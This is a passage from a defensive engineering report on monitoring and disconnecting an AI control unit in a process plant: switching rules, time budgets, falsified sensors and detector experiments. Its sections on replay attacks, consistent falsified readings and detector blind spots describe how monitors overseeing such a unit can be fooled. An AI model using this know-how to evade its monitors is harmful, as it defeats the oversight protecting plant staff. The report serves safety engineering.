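*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to apply the rule. Engineers shrink the recoverable set by a margin equal to the process's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks, and the monitor switches as soon as the process leaves the smaller set. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, uses a margin of two checking intervals to allow for a process that enters the danger zone just after a check. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for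 Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the backup takes over when the remaining time falls to one interval, but the proof assumes that switching is instantaneous, so engineers have to add the time the plant's switch and valves take.

Limiting the AI unit's authority also gives the monitor more time. If the unit can move a valve by only 5 percentage points, its worst output changes the process more slowly than if it could open the valve fully, so the margin can be narrower.

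How far ahead the monitor should look has to be decided partly by experiment. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared look-aheads of one to eight steps. Monitors that looked one or two steps ahead reacted too late, and four steps gave the best compromise. On runs without injected faults, the rate of false rejections rose from 1% at one step to 11% at six but fell back to 2% at eight. A longer look-ahead therefore does not always cause more needless switches, and a plant would have to test different look-aheads on its own system.

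### Computing the recoverable set

One line of algebra gives the recoverable set for the car, but engineers have to approximate it for a reactor with many interacting variables. They usually choose a method that underestimates it.

The oldest method uses a Lyapunov function, a formula that assigns each state a number, like a measure of stored energy, which always falls while the backup controller is running. If every state with a value below 1 is within the limits, a process that starts below 1 can never leave them. Hobbs and colleagues work through a weight on a spring with a damper, whose position x and speed v must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is

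V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under the backup, V changes at a rate of −0.2x² − 2v², which is negative everywhere except at rest in the centre. The region where V is below 1 fits inside the limits, so every state in it is proven recoverable. But a weight at rest at x = 0.95 has a V of about 1.08, so it falls outside the region, even though the spring and damper would return it to the centre without breaking either limit. A monitor using this formula would disconnect the controller there unnecessarily.

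A barrier function has to meet a weaker condition than a Lyapunov function. It is positive inside the region and zero on the boundary, and engineers have to show only that it does not decrease at the boundary. The process can then move around inside the region without settling, so the region can be larger. Finding a suitable barrier function is still difficult. According to Hobbs and colleagues, software can search for either kind of function automatically if the plant's equations are polynomials, though the search takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

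Reachability analysis calculates every state the process could reach under all permitted commands and disturbances. One version divides the range of each variable into a grid. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 grid points and six need a trillion, so the method soon becomes impossible for a whole plant. Hobbs and colleagues note that methods for describing the set of recoverable states in advance generally scale badly to complex systems and may greatly underestimate the set's size.

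A computer can check whether the plant's present state is recoverable without describing the whole set of recoverable states. At every check, it simulates what would happen if the backup took over immediately. The state is recoverable if the simulated process stays within its limits and ends in a small region already known to be safe, such as a reactor at low temperature with its feed closed. The simulation has to be accurate, and errors grow as it runs further ahead. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) combined the two ideas for autonomous vehicles by computing reachable states during operation, over short periods only.

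F-16 fighters already use this kind of look-ahead. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System projects the path of a fixed recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a pull-up, and takes control when that path would come too close to the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that it saved a student pilot who passed out in a turn in May 2016. Unlike an aircraft, which has one dominant danger and a well-understood recovery, a chemical plant may have several dangers that call for opposite actions.

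More recent work tries to recover the performance lost to cautious estimates. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* does part of the calculation in advance and builds the safe region during operation to suit current conditions. It also lets the system choose among several backup controllers, which enlarges the range in which the learned controller may work. The design kept a mobile robot safe under injected faults, but the paper reports no test against an intruder who adapts to the monitor.

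### The time budget

In a plant, the switching rule becomes a comparison of times:

detection + decision + switching + actuator delay < time to the limit

The actuator delay lasts from the backup's first command until the process responds. The time budget must start when the intruder begins to push the process, because the process keeps moving while the detector collects evidence.

The following numbers are illustrative. A reactor runs at 185 °C, and its safety instrumented system shuts it down at 200 °C. The AI unit's worst possible output raises the temperature by 0.05 °C per second, so the reactor reaches the limit after 15 ÷ 0.05 = 300 seconds. Detection takes 60 seconds, switching takes 2 seconds, and the backup's cooling needs 90 seconds to take effect. The temperature rises at the worst rate until the cooling takes effect, then stops rising. Asking an operator to confirm the disconnection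 adds 180 seconds.

| Event | Automatic cut | Cut after operator confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder starts to push | 0 s, 185.0 °C | 0 s, 185.0 °C |
| Detector raises the alarm | 60 s, 188.0 °C | 60 s, 188.0 °C |
| Operator confirms | not needed | 240 s, 197.0 °C |
| Backup controller takes over | 62 s, 188.1 °C | 242 s, 197.1 °C |
| Cooling takes hold | 152 s, 192.6 °C | 332 s, 201.6 °C |

The automatic cut leaves a margin of 7.4 °C. When an operator must confirm the cut, the reactor shuts down, even though the backup takes over at 197.1 °C, below the 200 °C limit. The temperature rises another 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 °C during the cooling delay, so the backup can prevent a shutdown only if it takes over by 195.5 °C. The process had already passed that temperature when the operator decided.

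The highest starting temperature at which the plant can afford to wait for confirmation is

200 − 0.05 × (60 + 180 + 2 + 90) = 183.4 °C

For an automatic cut, the same calculation gives 192.4 °C. The plant could therefore run the reactor 1.6 °C cooler and keep the confirmation step, or stay at 185 °C and let the control system disconnect the unit without confirmation. At 185 °C, an operator would have 148 seconds to decide instead of 180.

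A combined design could send the alarm to the operator and have a separate check in the control system disconnect the unit at 195 °C if nobody has answered. With one second between checks, the temperature peaks at about 199.7 °C, and the operator has 140 seconds to answer the alarm. This arrangement is an inference from the switching rule, and it works only if the temperature reading is genuine.

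The worst-case rate of rise in the budget must be the fastest rate anywhere between the starting temperature and the limit, because many reactions speed up as they get hotter. Suppose the rate is 0.05 °C per second at 185 °C and doubles with every 10 °C. The reactor then reaches 200 °C after about 187 seconds, instead of 300 at a constant rate. An automatic cut still works, with a peak of 195.8 °C, but the operator has only about 34 seconds.

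Al-Eryani shows that tuning a monitor for fewer false alarms requires a wider trigger threshold, which uses up some of the same margin of time or distance as the delays. Using old data has a similar effect. In one of his simulations, the monitor estimated the state from a series of past readings. The process stayed within its limits when the monitor projected that estimate forward to the present, but when it used the older state directly, the process left the safe set at step 16, two steps before the monitor switched.

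### Safe controllability

Some plant operations are sequences of steps, such as filling a vessel, closing a valve and starting a mixer. Carvalho, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems*, studied when such a plant can detect an attack early enough to prevent damage. They modelled the plant as a finite set of states connected by events. A supervisor, the program that runs the sequence, can forbid some events, such as opening a valve, but not others, such as a reaction starting. The attacker can allow an event the supervisor has forbidden, hide a sensor event or insert a false one.

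The plant is safely controllable if, on every path from an attack to an unsafe state, the detector establishes with certainty that an attack has occurred, and the supervisor can then disable at least one later event before the plant reaches the unsafe state. Carvalho and colleagues prove that, with their defence, the plant avoids every unsafe state if and only if it has this property.

To test for it, they build a diagnoser, a second model that tracks every state consistent with the events seen so far and labels each possibility as attacked or not. The plant fails the test in any of three cases:

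- It can reach an unsafe state while the detector is still uncertain.
- It is already in an unsafe state when the detector becomes certain.
- After detection, events that the supervisor cannot forbid can still carry it to an unsafe state.

One of their small examples fails in the last way. The attacker allows a forbidden event, the detector registers it at once, and an unstoppable event then takes the system to the unsafe state. In a plant, an intruder might similarly open a reactant valve before the cooling is on. The valve's position sensor would report the opening immediately, but nobody could stop the reaction. A faster detector would not help, so engineers would have to change the plant, for example by adding a second valve that the intruder cannot reach.

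The diagnoser can grow exponentially with the number of plant states. Carvalho and colleagues also give a test that grows only polynomially, but it works at the design stage and cannot run as a live detector. For attacks that allow forbidden events, engineers can test against an attacker who attacks at every opportunity, because a plant that passes is also safe against one who attacks less often.

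A standard traffic example shows the limit of detection. Two vehicles share a one-way road divided into sections, and a supervisor controls the lights so that they never occupy the same section. If the attacker inserts a false report that the leading vehicle has moved on, the supervisor lets the other one advance and both end up in the same section. The reports match those of an ordinary journey exactly, so the attack cannot be detected from them.

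Once the detector has confirmed an attack, the defence in this model permanently disables every controllable event. Carvalho and colleagues chose this conservative response for safety and left refinements for later work. It would stop a batch process partway through its sequence, and in a reactor that needs constant cooling adjustments, it could block those adjustments along with the attack. An attack can also halt production without any response from the defence. In the traffic example, when the attacker hid certain sensor events, the vehicles never collided but could become permanently stuck.

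Disconnecting an AI unit differs from this defence in two ways. First, the model assumes that the attacker keeps control of the compromised actuators after detection, whereas a working disconnection switch removes that control. A plant that fails the last condition might therefore pass once it has a switch. Second, the backup controller continues to act, so engineers would have to add its behaviour to the model and repeat the test. The model also does not measure time, so it can show that detection comes before the last preventable event but not by how many seconds. The plant therefore still needs the time budget.

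### Switching back and forth

The rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture* avoided rapid switching by returning control to its neural network only when it was farther from an obstacle than the distance that triggered the switch. Hobbs and colleagues call such switching "chatter" and warn that it can wear out actuators. *SOTER* notes that a narrow gap between the conditions for switching away and switching back lets the high-performance controller run for more of the time but makes the system more likely to switch back and forth.

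Rapid switching can also destabilise a process that either controller could stabilise alone. Each controller may pass through a temporary disturbance before it settles, and a switch at the wrong moment adds one disturbance to another. A minimum dwell time, the shortest period for which a controller must stay in charge, prevents this. Suppose each controller reduces a measure of the disturbance at a rate λ, and each switch can multiply that measure by up to μ. After a dwell time τ, the measure has changed by a factor of at most

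μ · e^(−λτ)

which is below 1 if τ is longer than (ln μ) ÷ λ. If a switch can multiply the disturbance by 4 and each controller reduces it by 1% a second, the dwell time must exceed about 139 seconds.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) calculates a minimum dwell time for switching from a learned controller to a fallback in linear systems whose behaviour is not fully known at the start. Such calculations assume that every controller involved stabilises the process, which a compromised AI unit may not do. The plant should therefore apply the dwell time only to the backup. Keeping the AI unit in charge for at least 139 seconds would give an intruder almost half the time needed to bring the example reactor from 185 °C to its limit. Dwell time matters little after a suspected intrusion if the switch stays on the backup until a person releases it.

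### Falsified sensor readings

The switching rule and the time budget assume that the monitor has accurate information about the state of the process. Parker, Wu and Christofides, in *Cybersecurity in Process Control, Operations, and Supply Chain*, describe sensor attacks on chemical processes that exploit this assumption. In one, the attacker reports the most extreme values that still lie inside the region the controller can stabilise. The controller responds to a false emergency, while an alarm based on the edge of that region does not go off. In another, the attacker starts with a small error and multiplies it at each step, so the early readings look normal.

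Al-Eryani worked out when a monitor can still make the right decision. If two thermometers on a reactor read 185 °C and 198 °C and an intruder may control one of them, nobody can tell which reading is genuine. With three thermometers, the two uncompromised ones agree. In general, if the intruder may control q sensors, the sensors left after removing any 2q must still be enough to determine the state. They don't all have to measure the same quantity, because a flow and a pressure together may be enough to calculate a temperature. They also need to determine only the quantities that matter for safety, which can make the condition easier to meet.

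If the plant does not meet the condition, an attacker can produce readings that fit both a safe state and an unsafe one. Al-Eryani simulated this in a model of a six-cell mobile phone network, where a load of 1 meant overload. A monitor that used the attacker's version of the state never switched, and the load reached 52.9. A monitor that checked every state consistent with the readings, and switched if any was too close to the limit, kept the load to 0.58.

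The system can stay safe even when some readings are falsified, but an intruder who falsifies them can force a switch to the backup. This may be tolerable in a plant if the backup can run the process well. The backup also needs either trustworthy readings or a fixed response, such as full cooling, that is safe without them.

Trusted sensors, which the attacker cannot influence, are the most effective remedy in Al-Eryani's results. With two of them, the network tolerated one corrupted channel. With three, it tolerated corruption in all six other channels, because the trusted sensors alone could determine the state. The number three applies only to that network. In a plant, the disconnection switch should likewise have enough sensors of its own, out of reach of the AI unit and its host, to determine whether the process is recoverable.

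Comparing the messages of several AI agents with one another is not enough to detect a compromise. Al-Eryani built a monitor that lowered its trust in an agent whose report disagreed with the others. It cut the trust score of an agent that was simply wrong from 1.00 to 0.02. But when the attacker fed the agents consistent false readings, no score fell below 0.48, even though the network went far into overload.

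These results come from a single-author preprint that uses a simplified linear model, and the main attack requires exact knowledge of the system. With a 1% error in the attacker's model, the attack became detectable in 92% of trials. An intruder who knows a plant only roughly may therefore be detectable.

In *Safe Control of Networked Chemical Process Plants Under Cyber-Attacks*, Kim, Mete and Kumar describe a control loop that stops using its sensors when it detects an attack on them. It detects the attack by watermarking, which means adding a small secret signal to the commands and checking that the readings respond to it. The loop then switches to readings estimated by a model fitted before the attack. They report success in simulations and an experiment, though watermarking has theoretical guarantees only for linear systems with random noise. Estimates will drift without fresh measurements,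 so the method is best suited to keeping the process steady while staff restore a trusted sensor.

### Wrong models, large disturbances and a compromised switch

An error in the plant model reduces the safety margin, and a plant operating at the edge of its calculated safe set has no protection against such an error. If deposits on the example reactor's cooling coil lengthen the cooling delay from 90 to 120 seconds, the temperature after an automatic cut at 185 °C peaks at 194.1 °C, which is still safe. After a cut at 192.4 °C, the highest starting temperature the original budget allowed, it peaks at 192.4 + 9.1 = 201.5 °C, which is unsafe.

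Small errors can also make a plant look better protected than it is. When Al-Eryani fitted his network model to recorded data, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated number of tolerable corrupted channels from one, the correct value, to three. Because of the error, sensors that carried no information about part of the state appeared to carry a tiny amount, far too little to detect through real noise. Engineers can avoid this by counting only sensor information that exceeds a stated minimum.

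Some methods try to correct the model or test it during operation. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) cites a version of Simplex whose backup estimates the model error and compensates for it, provided the error stays within a known bound. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for barrier functions produced by machine learning. The monitor accumulates evidence that the barrier condition no longer holds and can trigger an intervention. The probability of a false alarm during a run has a fixed upper limit. An intruder who supplies the monitor's data could still make it give wrong results.

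The proofs also require a bound on disturbances, such as changes in the feed or the cooling water. The guarantee no longer holds if a disturbance exceeds that bound, although spare margin may still keep the process safe. In the example, the automatic cut works from 185 °C for any rise up to 15 ÷ 152, or about 0.099 °C per second, almost twice the assumed worst case. Al-Eryani tested the equivalent in his network by adding real traffic without falsifying any reading. The backup kept the network within its limits at 2 extra sessions per period but not at 5. The monitor switched correctly both times, so the backup's limited capacity caused the failure. If the bound is only statistical, as with ordinary measurement noise, the guarantee holds only with a certain probability.

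These proofs hold only if the backup and the switch are uncompromised. Al-Eryani explicitly excludes attackers who alter the underlying equipment, and Carvalho and colleagues assume the supervisor and the detector are intact. If the backup or switch is compromised, the plant depends on protection outside the loop, such as an independent SIS or a mechanical relief valve.

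## Detection experiments: missed intrusions and false alarms

The time budget in the previous section assumes that a detector raises an alarm within a known time. In experiments, detectors sometimes miss attacks and sometimes raise alarms when nothing is wrong. A plant's engineers need to know how often a detector makes each error before they let it start a disconnection.

### What can trigger a disconnection

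**Network and host monitoring.** A network monitor looks for unusual traffic, such as an unfamiliar machine contacting the PLC. Das, Werth and Morris (2025), in *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers*, put one inside the PLC, where every message from an operator's screen or an engineering workstation had to pass through it. The monitor calculates 14 measures of the messages' size, timing and origin, without using their content, and compares them with normal traffic. On a scale model of an oil terminal loading tanker trucks, it missed no attacks and raised very few false alarms. It added a median of about 2 milliseconds to each message. When it detects a flood of messages or repeated false commands, it blocks the sender's address. If the sender were an AI unit's host, this would amount to a network cut.

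A compromised AI unit can send a setpoint of 78 °C instead of 70 °C in a message of the usual size at the usual time, and a monitor that checks only message size and timing would probably let it through. Eggers and Anderson note in the Idaho National Laboratory paper *Twenty Years and Counting* (2023) that traditional intrusion detection does not track the physical process.

A host monitor runs on the AI unit's computer and checks for changes in its programs, memory or workload. It can detect an intruder who has not yet changed anything in the industrial process. But an intruder with full control of the computer can disable the monitor or falsify its reports, so the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that there is no intruder.

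**Checks on the AI unit.** Three checks follow from how the unit works, but the experiments below did not test them on an AI unit.

A file hash is a short fingerprint of the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. A separate, trusted machine should compute it. The check detects a replaced model but not one poisoned before the plant recorded the hash. It also does not detect false inputs or an intruder who changes the model's output without altering the file.

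An output bound flags any value outside a fixed range, such as a setpoint above 73 °C. It is simple and reliable, but it misses an intruder who keeps every value inside the range.

The third check compares the unit's output with a reference controller's output on the same readings. A conventional controller's output will often differ from a healthy AI unit's, so an identical copy of the model on separate hardware is a better reference. If the model has no random element and has stopped learning, both copies should give the same output, and a lasting difference points to tampering with the model, the host or the link. However, the outputs will still match if both copies were poisoned in training or receive the same false reading.

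**Process-based detectors** compare readings and commands with how the process normally behaves. They can respond to an intrusion by any route, provided it affects the data. They can also respond to a stuck valve or a change of feed, which causes most of the difficulty in using them.

### How process-based detectors score a reading

The simplest score is the residual, the difference between a measured value and a model's prediction:

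r = measured value − predicted value

In *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021), Lesi, Juliato and colleagues used this method on a small electric motor at Intel. Their model predicted the motor's speed every 50 milliseconds as 0.91 times the previous speed plus 0.095 times the previous command. The residual r is never exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, engineers can calculate the threshold for (r/σ)² that gives their chosen false-alarm rate.

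Suppose σ is 0.4 °C on the heated tank. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per reading, the threshold is 10.8, so the alarm sounds when the residual exceeds about 1.3 °C. For a rate of one in a million, the threshold is 23.9, which corresponds to a residual of about 2 °C. The lower rate lets an intruder falsify the temperature by more without setting off the alarm.

The residual test treats each reading separately, so a small, persistent error can escape it. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up the evidence:

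S_k = max(0, S_(k−1) + r_k/σ − b)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting the allowance b at each reading keeps ordinary noise from accumulating. With b = 0.5 and h = 5, a steady offset of 0.4 °C sets off the alarm after about 10 readings on average, or five minutes if readings arrive every 30 seconds. A single-reading test for high temperatures would need about 55 readings, or 27 minutes, at a similar false-alarm rate. An intruder who keeps the offset well below 0.2 °C can still avoid the CUSUM alarm for a long time, because the allowance cancels the offset.

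Hotelling's T-squared combines many sensors into one score:

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their normal averages, and S is a table of how they vary together. The score T² measures how far the readings are from normal operation, taking correlations into account. Suppose two sensors, such as steam flow and valve position, have a correlation of 0.9. The threshold for a 0.1% false-alarm rate is about 14. If both readings are 2 standard deviations above average, T² is about 4, well below the threshold. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, T² is 80, although neither reading is unusual on its own.

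### Eleven detectors on a simulator and a sodium loop

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory in the US, is the most relevant comparison of such detectors. Blakely tested 11 detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant, with 53 channels of data, and on a real test loop that circulates molten sodium, with 143 channels.

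The detectors belonged to four families:

- The classical family consisted of T-squared, two other long-established statistical methods and a change-point detector, which responds to sudden changes in a signal. One of the statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA), reduces the readings to a few main patterns and scores whatever those patterns leave unexplained.
- The neural family had an autoencoder, which compresses the readings and scores the error when it rebuilds them, and a forecaster, which scores the error in its predictions.
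- The two dependency detectors check whether the usual statistical relationships between channels still hold.
- The three causal detectors estimate which channels drive which others and look for changes in that structure.

Blakely trained the detectors on normal data, then altered copies of the data to imitate attacks. The sodium loop allowed nine kinds of disturbance, and the simulator allowed seven because it lacked the equipment for the other two. Each kind had four tiers of severity. Tier 1 values stay within the channel's normal operating range. Tier 2 values often go well beyond that but stay within the channel's permitted range. Tier 3 values are concentrated near the ends of the permitted range, and tier 4 values can fall outside it, although in the main tests Blakely reset those values to the limit.

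The main results are for tier 2, because an ordinary limit alarm cannot detect a value inside the permitted range. Blakely set each threshold so that the detector flagged at most 0.1% of normal readings. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector in each family flagged, first on the sodium loop and then on the simulator.

| Disturbance | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
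|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors moved together | 1.00 / – | 0.12 / – | 0.02 / – | 1.00 / – |
| Oscillating flow readings | 0.06 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.34 | 0.00 / 0.84 | 0.04 / 1.00 |
| Small setpoint changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.65 / 1.00 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.90 | 0.02 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
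| Related channels moved consistently | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.41 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.09 / 0.83 |
| Sensors fixed at an abnormal value | 1.00 / – | 0.10 / – | 0.02 / – | 0.00 / – |
| Reduced sensor precision with added noise | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.79 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.07 / 1.00 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Slow drift with missing readings | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 1.00 |

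The classical detectors performed best on the real loop, scoring 1.00 on seven of the nine disturbances. Their score on oscillating flow, however, fell from 1.00 on the simulator to 0.06 on the loop. The neural detectors scored no higher than 0.12 on the loop, although they had caught every altered reading of a drifting sensor on the simulator. The dependency detectors did well on the simulator but failed on every loop disturbance except one. A plant that chose a neural or dependency detector based on simulator results could therefore install one that misses most altered readings.

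The detectors' rankings were more consistent between the two processes than their scores were. Detectors that did well on one process tended to do well on the other, but about 22% of the pairs switched order at the 0.1% rate. The association was not statistically significant when Blakely used tier 2 alone.

Of the nine attacks, the one that imitates an operator's setpoint changes is closest to a compromised AI unit that writes setpoints. The classical family of detectors caught it on both processes. But the study involved no AI unit, and a plant with one may record many small setpoint changes every day. Detectors trained on that record would classify such changes as normal, so malicious ones would probably be harder to detect.

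### Blind spots and replayed readings

Every family scored zero on replay attacks, in which the intruder records the plant's readings during normal operation and later sends them in place of the live ones. The replayed values are real measurements, so they have the usual levels, noise and correlations. Li, in *Passive Methods for Detection of Subtle Process Variations*, also describes replay as an easy way around conventional anomaly detection. The attack is easier when the process runs steadily, because readings from different hours look alike. Watermarking, in which Kim and colleagues add a secret signal to the commands, is better suited to detecting replay because old readings will not contain the current signal.

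Other blind spots were specific to particular detectors. The change-point detector measures how quickly readings change, so on the loop it did no better than chance when related channels shifted by a constant amount. It did worse than chance when sensors were fixed at one value, because a frozen sensor's readings vary less than a healthy one's. PCA and T-squared separated those frozen sensors from normal data almost perfectly. Blakely concludes that a plant relying on a few classical detectors should choose ones that measure different things.

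Three of the four classical detectors were added to the study late. *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Blakely, 2026), a set of slides from April 2026, lists eight detectors, of which only the change-point detector is classical. On at least two disturbances, the classical family's score of 1.00 must have come from one of the added detectors. Without these older and simpler methods, the study's detection results on the real loop would have been much worse.

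A plain limit alarm produced no false alarms but detected too little to be a substitute. Across the disturbances it could respond to, its median detection rate was zero through tier 3 and 0.109 at tier 4, even without the cut at the limits.

### How far to trust the scores

The two processes differ in other ways besides one being real and the other simulated, so the study cannot show that simulation caused the gap. Blakely cites an earlier benchmark in which Hartung and colleagues tested 30 methods on ordinary process faults. They also found much lower scores on real pilot plants than those usually published for the Tennessee Eastman simulator, which makes it less likely that the gap comes from a peculiarity of the sodium loop.

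A detector that scores 1.00 at tier 2 may still miss a subtle attack. Tier 2 values have a standard deviation of about one-sixth of the channel's permitted range, or 10 °C for a sensor permitted to read between 180 and 240 °C. A patient intruder would make smaller changes, and a well-informed one would test them against the detector first. None of the simulated attacks adapted to the detectors. Blakely also altered recorded data, so the controllers could not respond to the disturbances as they would in a running plant. Nobody knows whether that response would make the disturbances easier or harder to detect.

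The scores are calculated per reading rather than per attack, so some low scores look worse than they are. With readings every 30 seconds, an hour-long attack spans 120 readings. A detector that flags 6% of them raises about seven flags, compared with an average of 0.12 in a normal hour, and an operator might well notice that. But the score doesn't show when the first flag appears, and it can come too late for the plant to recover.

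Blakely tested the detectors on the same period they were trained on and set their thresholds with training data, so they may raise more false alarms than the stated 0.1% on new data. The effect may differ between detector families, since a neural network can fit its training data more closely than a simple statistical method. The causal results are less stable than the others, and four of their nine scores on the loop changed by more than 0.06 when Blakely left out a single random run.

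The sodium loop was in a steady state in 96.4% of the labelled segments, with no startups or shutdowns. Blakely expects neural detectors to do better in plants that often change their operating conditions, but the study could not test this. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) describes the difficulty in factories that make several products. A single model trained on all the products has to accept a wider range of behaviour as normal, so an attack can more easily go unnoticed.

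The study is also a preprint by a single author. The replay result and the change-point detector's blind spots are its most reliable findings, because they follow from how the detectors calculate their scores. The exact detection rates are specific to these two processes and settings.

### Earlier results from Argonne and a water plant

An earlier Argonne study used the laboratory's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, which circulates sodium like a reactor's cooling system but has no nuclear core. *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 243 experiments with four detectors, 12 attack scenarios and five levels of severity. The experiments measured each detector's area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the detector scores an altered reading higher than a normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no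 better than chance. The change-point detector averaged 0.785, the neural forecaster 0.636, the dependency detector 0.621 and the autoencoder 0.580.

(A later paper by the same team, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, gives the same averages but counts 300 experiments and 15 scenarios. Neither version explains the difference.)

AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no control room could use. The 2025 study set the alarm thresholds of its neural detectors at the 85th percentile of normal scores, so they would flag about 15% of normal readings, or 432 false alarms a day at one reading every 30 seconds. The other two detectors used the 95th percentile, which gives 144 a day. The October 2026 study fixed the false-alarm rate first, so it is more useful for deciding whether a detector can trigger a disconnection.

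The earlier study also found that an attack's severity had little effect on how easily the detectors found it. In two scenarios, stronger attacks tended to be slightly harder to detect. A high anomaly score is therefore poor evidence that an intrusion is serious.

Results from a water-treatment testbed called SWaT look much better, although they count whole attacks and so are not comparable with Blakely's shares of readings. Communications of the ACM's *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks* reports that University of Bristol researchers ran a statistical method and a neural network on SWaT data, and that together the two detectors flagged all but one of 41 attacks. The statistical method caught more attacks but raised more false alarms, and each detector found attacks that the other missed. About 94% of the dataset's 946,722 records are normal, so even a detector with a false-alarm rate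 of 0.1% would flag nearly 900 normal records, more than 20 for every attack.

### Three false alarms a day

A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, that gives

2,880 × 0.001 ≈ 2.9 false alarms a day, or about 1,050 a year

At a 1% error rate, the detector raises about 29 false alarms a day. Faster sampling increases that number. Eggers and Anderson describe a detector that checks data every second and is wrong 2% of the time, which produces 1,728 false alarms a day. They expect staff to ignore such a system or stop using it.

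Three alarms a day may be acceptable if someone only has to look at a screen, although they add to the operator's existing alarm load. They are not acceptable if each one disconnects the AI unit, because the plant would have to check and reconnect the unit three times a day, almost always after a false alarm. Suppose a plant suffers one real intrusion a year and its detector never misses one. The detector still raises about 1,050 false alarms a year, so the chance that any particular alarm is genuine is about 0.1%. If intrusions happen once in ten years, the chance is about 0.01%.

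These figures are upper estimates of the number of interruptions. False alarms often come in runs, and an operator may experience ten consecutive flags as one event. Some detectors also make decisions less often than once per reading. Blakely's neural forecaster gives about one score for every 20 readings.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. To get about one false alarm a year, the plant needs a rate of roughly one in a million readings, a figure that Lesi and colleagues use as an example. The threshold is easy to calculate if the noise is normal and independent, but noise in real process data seldom is, and engineers would need a very long record to check the result. Blakely's April slides describe 134 days of data from the sodium loop, or about 386,000 readings per sensor. At a rate of one in a million, a record of that length would contain 0.4 false alarms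 on average, too few to tell whether the true rate is one a year or several.

A statistical detector should therefore not disconnect the unit on its own. The switching rule in the previous section is an exception because it responds to the state of the plant, disconnecting the unit when the process is about to leave the recoverable set, whether or not there is an intruder. A confirmed hash mismatch is also an exception because random noise in the process does not cause it. Its most likely innocent cause is a software update, which staff can record in advance.

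### Requiring two detectors to agree

If two detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, the probability that both raise a false alarm on the same reading is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. With about 1.05 million readings a year, this would happen about once a year.

Two detectors rarely respond at the same moment. A residual test may react to a jump immediately, while a CUSUM takes several minutes to respond to a drift. If the plant counts alarms within five minutes of each other as agreement, each false alarm from the first detector has about 20 chances to coincide with one from the second, and false disconnections rise to about 21 a year.

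More seriously, the two detectors' errors are often not independent. When a pump trips, a feed changes or maintenance staff open a valve, the process behaves differently, and both detectors may raise an alarm because both use data from that process. Blakely and colleagues warn in the 2025 study that setpoint changes and maintenance can look like attacks unless someone marks them in the data. If only one in ten of each detector's false alarms comes from an upset that triggers both, they will raise a false alarm together about 105 times a year.

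| Rule for disconnecting the unit | False disconnections a year |
|---|---|
| One detector at 1% | about 10,500 |
| One detector at 0.1% | about 1,050 |
| Two at 0.1%, independent, same reading | about 1 |
| Two at 0.1%, independent, within five minutes | about 21 |
| Two at 0.1%, same reading, one false alarm in ten shared | about 105 |

Two process-based detectors are therefore a weak combination, even if one is statistical and the other neural. A better combination is a process-based detector and a check that a process upset cannot affect, such as a file hash, a second copy of the model or a network monitor. A change of feed shifts the temperature residual but does not alter the model file. Planned work can still trigger both, for example if staff update the AI unit during a production change, so the plant needs a way to mark such periods.

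Requiring detectors to agree also makes missed attacks more likely. Two independent detectors that each catch 90% of attacks will both catch only 81%. If one cannot detect replay attacks, the pair will miss all of them. Eggers and Anderson recommend several overlapping detectors so that one can catch what another misses. But if any one of four detectors, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, can raise the alarm, there may be as many as 12 false alarms a day. A reasonable compromise is to let any one detector trigger an investigation but require two different kinds of evidence before an automatic disconnection. This compromise is inferred from the error rates, and nobody has tested it on an AI unit.

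### Telling a compromised controller from a falsified sensor

Even a correct alarm may not tell the crew whether to disconnect the AI unit. If the intruder has falsified a sensor that the backup controller also uses, disconnecting the unit will not help.

Lesi and colleagues addressed this by modelling the controller as well as the process. Their detector calculates two residuals. The process residual shows whether the readings fit the commands the actuator received, and the controller residual shows whether the commands fit the readings the controller received.

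Suppose an intruder takes over the heated tank's controller and opens the steam valve to 90%. The liquid heats up as expected for that much steam, so the process residual stays small. But a healthy controller would not have sent that command, so the controller residual is large. If the intruder instead makes the temperature sensor read eight degrees low, the controller responds correctly to the false reading and the controller residual stays small. The process residual grows because the reading doesn't match the amount of steam going in.

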